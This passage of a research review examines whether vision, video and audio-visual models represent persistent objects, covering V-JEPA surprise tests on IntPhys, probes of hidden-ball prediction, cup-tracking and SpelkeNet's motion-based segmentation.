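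For both named and unnamed points in photographs, the information seems to get lost earlier, before it reaches the last position. Qwen3-VL-8B's visual tokens contained the match more often than its answers did, but the probe at the last position did no better than the answers. Training only the 32 heads on 2,000 questions from SPair-71k raised accuracy on that dataset from 43.0% to 71.2%, and accuracy on squiggles from 41.4% to 55.1%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers reached 67.7% on SPair-71k, so the choice of heads mattered less than training some heads for the task. In InternVL3.5-8B, the equivalent training raised accuracy on the points but lowered it on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%, so learning to compare parts of real objects doesn't always help with comparing abstract shapes.

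### Larger models

Neither matching study included a large commercial model. Within the Qwen family, direct answers on squiggles improved from 29.0% with the 2B model to 57.1% with the 8B model. In the replication, the gap between the probe and the answers was smaller for the 32B model than for the 8B model on shapes, but about the same on photographs.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on reading grids whose filled cells appeared either as text symbols or as plain squares. All three scored 34 to 54 points higher with text symbols, on a measure that combines missed cells and false alarms. Squares do have a name, but the result fits the idea that models handle an image better when they can turn it into words. Newer models have since been released.

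*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests the more recent GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon. The models see one example of an unfamiliar concept and a few non-examples, then decide whether new pictures fit the concept. On artificial pictures, their best scores were 89% and 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, each concept in these pictures is a combination of attributes. A model could solve the task by listing those attributes in words, so a high score doesn't show that it can solve the task without words.

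In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models and people learned made-up names for 90 things, some of them novel, and then judged whether the names still applied to altered versions. Models applied the names more widely than people did. Teaching names therefore calls for caution, because a model may take a new name to stand for a kind of thing even when it has seen only one.

### Matching a shape without representing it as one thing

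Even perfect matching would be little evidence that a model represents a squiggle as one object. The vector score compares small squares of pixels, so a distinctive bend in the line could be enough to identify the right option. A trained model might use the same shortcut.

These tests also provide little evidence about individuation, because the four shapes in each picture all differ and the model never has to keep two identical ones apart. It could succeed with a list of the features at each place, which is feature-placing without names.

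Small changes to the pictures would make the test more informative. Researchers could draw two overlapping squiggles in the same colour and ask whether two dots lie on the same one, as in the two-dot experiment with photographs. Nearby dots would often lie on different squiggles, so neither distance nor category would reveal the answer. Researchers could also build all four options from the same bends joined in different orders. A model that matched only local details would then perform at chance, while one that represented the whole curve could still find the match.

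## Testing whether an object is followed across time, viewpoints and senses

Following a particular object is harder than matching a squiggle in two pictures by its shape, because the object may turn, disappear behind something or have a lookalike next to it. The persistence criterion requires a model to re-identify the object despite these difficulties. Testing this takes video or photographs of one scene from several sides, because a single photograph isn't enough. Sound allows another kind of test, such as whether a model attributes a bark and a patch of fur to the same dog.

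### Surprise as prediction error

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by showing them two similar events, one of them impossible, and comparing how long they look at each. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out or is gone when the screen drops. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran this kind of test on V-JEPA, a video model that learns without labels or captions.

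V-JEPA's encoder turns a clip of about three seconds into vectors, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames. During training, large blocks of the video are missing from the input, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors for those blocks. As in DINO, the target vectors come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's weights. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact flutter of a leaf.

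To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues give the trained model $C$ frames and compare its prediction for the next $M$ frames with what the video then shows:

$$S_t = \big\lVert p\big(f(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor and $g$ is the averaged copy, from which only the output vectors for the later frames are kept. The bars add up the absolute differences. Suppose the predictor outputs (1, 0) for the place where a ball should reappear. If the ball appears and its vector is (0.9, 0.1), the surprise is 0.2. If the place is empty and its vector is (0, 0.2), the surprise is 1.2. A video's score is its average surprise, and the model passes if the impossible video in a pair scores higher.

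V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel, with the context length that worked best on each. A smaller version of V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but did no better than untrained networks on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other.

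IntPhys also has a larger private test set, with separate results for events in plain view and events behind a screen. The table gives error rates for V-JEPA:

| Violation | Pairs: in view / hidden, % | Single videos: in view / hidden, % | People, single videos: in view / hidden, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| object vanishes or appears | 0.0 / 0.6 | 8.0 / 28.1 | 18 / 30 |
| object changes shape | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 29.7 | 22 / 30 |
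| object jumps to another place | 0.0 / 0.2 | 7.8 / 43.9 | 28 / 47 |

The two videos in a pair differ only in the violation, so the model answers correctly even if its prediction error is only slightly higher for the video that contains it. When the model judges a single video, its rate of wrong answers on hidden events rises towards the 50% expected from guessing, though people also find those videos hard. The near-perfect scores on pairs therefore show that the violation affects prediction error, but not that the effect is large compared with everything else that affects it.

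### Whether surprise requires objects

A model could pass these tests by predicting that patches change smoothly, without any state that represents the ball. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) separated whether an event is physically possible from how the object moves. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening at the same height. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at that height or kept falling, so each motion was physically possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

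V-JEPA 2, the successor model, had a higher average error for stopping in both settings. This was correct over the opening, where stopping is impossible, but wrong on the platform, where it is possible. With a single threshold for calling an event impossible, balanced accuracy was 81% over the opening and 27% on the platform. The error evidently depended on the sphere's path and not on whether that path was possible. The study is small and its authors are based at two schools, but the design is simple and they have released the code. It tests solidity, where Garrido and colleagues had already found V-JEPA weak, so it doesn't directly undermine the results on vanishing objects.

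In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained the predictor of V-JEPA 2 for 3,000 more steps on simple rendered scenes, then tested it on IntPhys. Its score rose from 84.2% to 94.3% when the objects in the training scenes moved normally, and to 93.8% when nothing moved. In a third version, every object jumped to a random place in every frame, so only the background persisted. The score still rose to 88.7%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came without any examples of persisting objects, probably because the model got used to rendered scenes. With a different way of averaging the errors, the third version did as well as the one where nothing moved. A higher IntPhys score alone is therefore not evidence that a model represents lasting objects.

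The total error also doesn't show where in the picture the error arises. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches where each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole frame. They tested a V-JEPA model trained on video from infants' head cameras. Early in training, when the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either score, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. By the end, they agreed on about 89% of pairs. Another model trained on infant video scored about 80% with the whole frame but 54% with the marked patches alone on videos that tested whether objects move continuously, so most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the picture.

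### Reading the prediction while the ball is hidden

Xie and Alanwar also looked for the hidden object directly, in the vectors that V-JEPA 2 predicts for the region it can't see. Their procedure needs no probe and no category names:

1. Render a ball that rolls across a textured background, and make two versions that are identical until a certain frame. In one the ball continues, and in the other it vanishes.
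2. From that frame on, remove the strip along the ball's path from the input. The two versions now look exactly alike to the model.
3. Have the predictor fill in the vectors $\hat z$ for the strip.
4. Encode both full versions and check which one the prediction is closer to.

The comparison in the last step is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

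A positive $e$ means the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. The table shows how often $e$ was positive in 60 scenes, using one of the larger versions of V-JEPA 2. The last two rows give the result of simply copying the vectors from the last moment the ball was in view.

| | 0 s, % | 0.27 s, % | 0.53 s, % | 1.07 s, % | 2.93 s, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
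| same strip, no ball ever shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| copy of last view, moving ball | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| copy of last view, stationary ball | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

The model's prediction lost track of a moving ball almost immediately, and it preserved a stationary ball less well than a copy of the last view would have. Yet the model scored 84.2% on IntPhys.

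Some information about the ball survived. At 0.27 seconds, $e$ was −0.030 with the ball and −0.094 when no ball had ever appeared. A difference like this lasted for the whole clip, but it was too small to bring the prediction closer to the right version.

The encoder did much better than the predictor. When a box closed over the ball, a linear probe on the encoder's vectors for the box detected the ball inside 91% to 100% of the time, for three and a half seconds. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output for the opened box, detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. But the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so its vectors for the closed box can contain information from earlier frames, when the ball was visible. This result therefore doesn't show that the encoder keeps a record of the ball from one moment to the next.

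These failures depend on how the researchers query the model. In training, about 90% of each clip is missing. When a similar share was missing in the test and the model saw the ball for longer beforehand, this version of V-JEPA 2 preserved the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though a smaller and a larger version did not. When much of the clip around a gap is visible, a model may fill the gap from those parts and make little use of the past. Further training on ordinary video also extended the smaller version's time to between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds, so learning to predict vectors doesn't rule out object permanence.

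Models still have difficulty following objects that stay out of sight for longer. In an example from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball should have reappeared after almost 200 frames, but a V-JEPA model's prediction error was no higher when the ball stayed missing than when it returned.

### Following one of several lookalikes

Xie and Alanwar's scenes contain just one ball, so a state that represents only "some ball is here" would be enough. The tests that Garrido and colleagues used don't include swaps of identical-looking objects either. Such a swap would need to have a visible consequence later. If two identical balls roll behind a screen and two come out, the pixels are the same whether or not the balls changed places, so the surprise score would be the same too.

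In the cups game, a ball goes under one of several identical cups, the cups move, and someone lifts one. A model that tracks the right cup should predict the ball under that cup and no other. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a version for models that generate video, in which the cups stand on a turntable that rotates by 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5, a commercial video generator, produced the rotation correctly but then showed someone lifting the cup that had arrived at the ball's original position. A model that the researchers had trained on such tasks showed the right cup being lifted. This single example doesn't show how often either model succeeds, but we would expect this kind of mistake from a model that represents the ball's location rather than the cup that hides it.

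Other results also suggest that models represent places better than things. Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that predicts a video one piece at a time, on a ball in a closed box. They compared how strongly it predicted a ball at the opening with how strongly it did so in a control scene where the ball had left the frame. After about two seconds, the prediction was stronger than in the control in 87% of scenes when the box had stayed put, but in only 23% when the box had moved. They also retrained V-JEPA 2's predictor on natural video in which a region goes missing partway through a clip, then tested it on a moving ball that had been out of view for 0.8 seconds. In 77% of cases, the predictor's output was closest to a scene with the ball stopped where it had disappeared, and in 18% it was closest to one with the ball in its true position. The position indices found in VLMs may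 also mark places instead of things.

Models with slots can represent an object's identity by keeping the same slot on it from frame to frame, but slots tend to lose track of objects that become hidden. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) detects that an object is hidden by comparing its slot's attention with that slot's past attention, and trains the model to follow the hidden position using only the place where the object reappears. On a set of synthetic videos, a reappearing object returned to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for an earlier slot model. This is the most direct measure of persistence among these studies, and the training uses no labels. However, it tests whether the model can tell lookalikes apart only to the extent that the videos contain them. An object that looks unlike everything else in view can get its slot back by its appearance,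 and the 86% combines these cases with those where lookalikes are present.

Little of this evidence concerns video-language models. Garrido and colleagues showed pairs of videos to Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked which video showed something impossible. Both models did only slightly better than untrained networks, and Qwen2-VL often gave the two answers almost equal probability. These models date from 2024, and the matching experiments on still pictures showed that wrong answers are weak evidence about what a model's vectors contain. I found no published study that examines the visual tokens of a video-language model while an object is hidden.

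### Objects as things that move together

Motion can also define what an object is. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argued that infants divide what they see into bounded units that move as wholes. By this definition, a mug is one object because pushing its handle moves all of it, so identifying it as one object doesn't require knowing the word "mug".

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built a model called SpelkeNet to apply this idea to still photographs. They trained it on about 7,000 hours of video to predict optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each part of a picture moves. To find the object at a chosen point, they give the model a photograph and a "virtual poke", a small movement at that point, and the model predicts how everything else would move. They repeat this with pokes in eight directions and calculate,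 for each place $u$,

$$m(u) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f_r\cdot d_r(u)$$

where $f_r$ is the poke and $d_r(u)$ the predicted movement at $u$. Suppose they poke a mug's handle two pixels to the right, and the model predicts that the mug's body moves 1.8 pixels to the right. The product is 3.6. A poke to the left should move the body left, which gives 3.6 again. Something that drifts right whatever happens to the mug, such as a passing car, gives 3.6 and then −3.6, so its average is zero. A threshold on $m$ then separates the mug from the rest.

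Pokes are ambiguous if the camera can move, because a shift to the right might mean only that the camera turned left. SpelkeNet therefore gets an extra token that specifies a still camera. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses a related method, which gives the model a few background patches that have stayed in place.

To build a benchmark, Venkatesh and colleagues selected 500 images and removed outlines of things that don't move as units, such as sky, fixed sinks and logos on bottles. SpelkeNet's segments had an average overlap of 0.68 with the remaining outlines. SAM2, a segmentation model that learned from human-made masks, scored 0.62, and thresholded attention maps from DINOv2 scored 0.49. When the models had to find all the objects without being given a starting point, SAM2 scored higher than SpelkeNet (0.68 against 0.57), partly because it proposes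 many more masks. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpelkeNet's successor, PSI, sets a new best score on this benchmark.

The advantage of this method over a same-object probe is that the grouping appears in the model's own prediction, so the model must be using whatever information produces it. SpelkeNet is also trained without labels, but people drew the benchmark's outlines and decided which things count as movable.

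Motion should separate similar-looking objects, because pushing one of two parked cars does not move the other. Venkatesh and colleagues show examples in which DINO merges several objects of the same kind and SpelkeNet keeps them apart. They do not score these cases separately, so it is unclear how often SpelkeNet succeeds. The comparison may also be unfair to DINO. *Objects as Addresses* found individual attention heads in DINOv2 that distinguish two copies of the same zebra, so the merging could come from how Venkatesh and colleagues read the attention maps.

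Under this definition, whether two stacked things count as one object can depend on which one is poked, although being the same object should work in both directions. Poking a plate also moves the napkin on it, but poking the napkin leaves the plate in place. SpelkeNet's segments follow this pattern of motion, so a poke at the bottom of a stack selects everything above it. The model predicts how a thing would move from a single photograph and doesn't have to find it again afterwards, so the benchmark tests unity and, to some extent, individuation, but not persistence.

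### The same thing from another side

For viewpoints, the usual test takes a patch in one photograph, finds the patch with the most similar vector in a photograph from another angle, and checks whether both show the same point on the same surface. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) say that an encoder represents three-dimensional structure only if its vectors encode the shape of the scene and are consistent across views in this way. They found several limitations in the frozen encoders they tested.

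*Less Decoder is More Encoder* (2026) cites two later extensions of these tests. One, from 2025, probes image encoders by reconstructing scenes from their vectors. The other, from June 2026, measures how much three-dimensional information video models encode. Fu and colleagues' task of finding the same point in another view is also a test of this kind, and DINOv2's vectors did much better on it than CLIP's.

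Such scores show that a representation stays constant, but not necessarily that it tracks a particular object. Suppose a camera moves from the front to the back of a room with two identical chairs. The chair that was on the left is now on the right, and a patch from the first view of it matches both chairs equally well by appearance. A vector that combined "chair leg" with "left" would match the wrong chair.

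An image encoder processes each photograph separately, so it cannot give a chair an arbitrary mark in one picture and the same mark in the next. It can match chairs across pictures only by something visible in both, such as a scratch on one chair or the window behind it. In Pylyshyn's terms, it has to rely on a description. A video model that processes both views together does not have this limit. We found no cross-view test, for either kind of model, that scores pairs of identical objects separately.

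### Sounds and the things that make them

Hamilton, Zisserman and colleagues (2024), in *Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"*, trained a model called DenseAV to connect sounds with places in a picture. One network turns the soundtrack of a video into vectors, and another does the same for the image. As with CLIP, training makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones, but DenseAV compares sound features with features from each place in the picture, not with one vector for the whole picture. These similarities form a map of where the sound seems to come from. DenseAV was trained without labels for where things are, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods at outlining what a sound or a spoken word refers to.

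DenseAV learned without written labels, but its training wasn't entirely label-free because its videos include speech, which can name the objects shown. Someone who films a dog, for example, may well say "dog". Hamilton and colleagues present the discovery of word meanings as one of the model's abilities.

The training also does little to make the model tell lookalikes apart. A bark fits a video with a dog better than one with a car, whichever dog is barking. The main evaluation uses semantic segmentation, which assigns every part of a picture to a category. If two dogs are in view and one barks, a model that highlights both would get a perfect score. To link the bark to one dog, the model would need to use a difference between them, such as a mouth that opens at the right moment. A video of two similar dogs that bark in turn would test this, but no such study has turned up.
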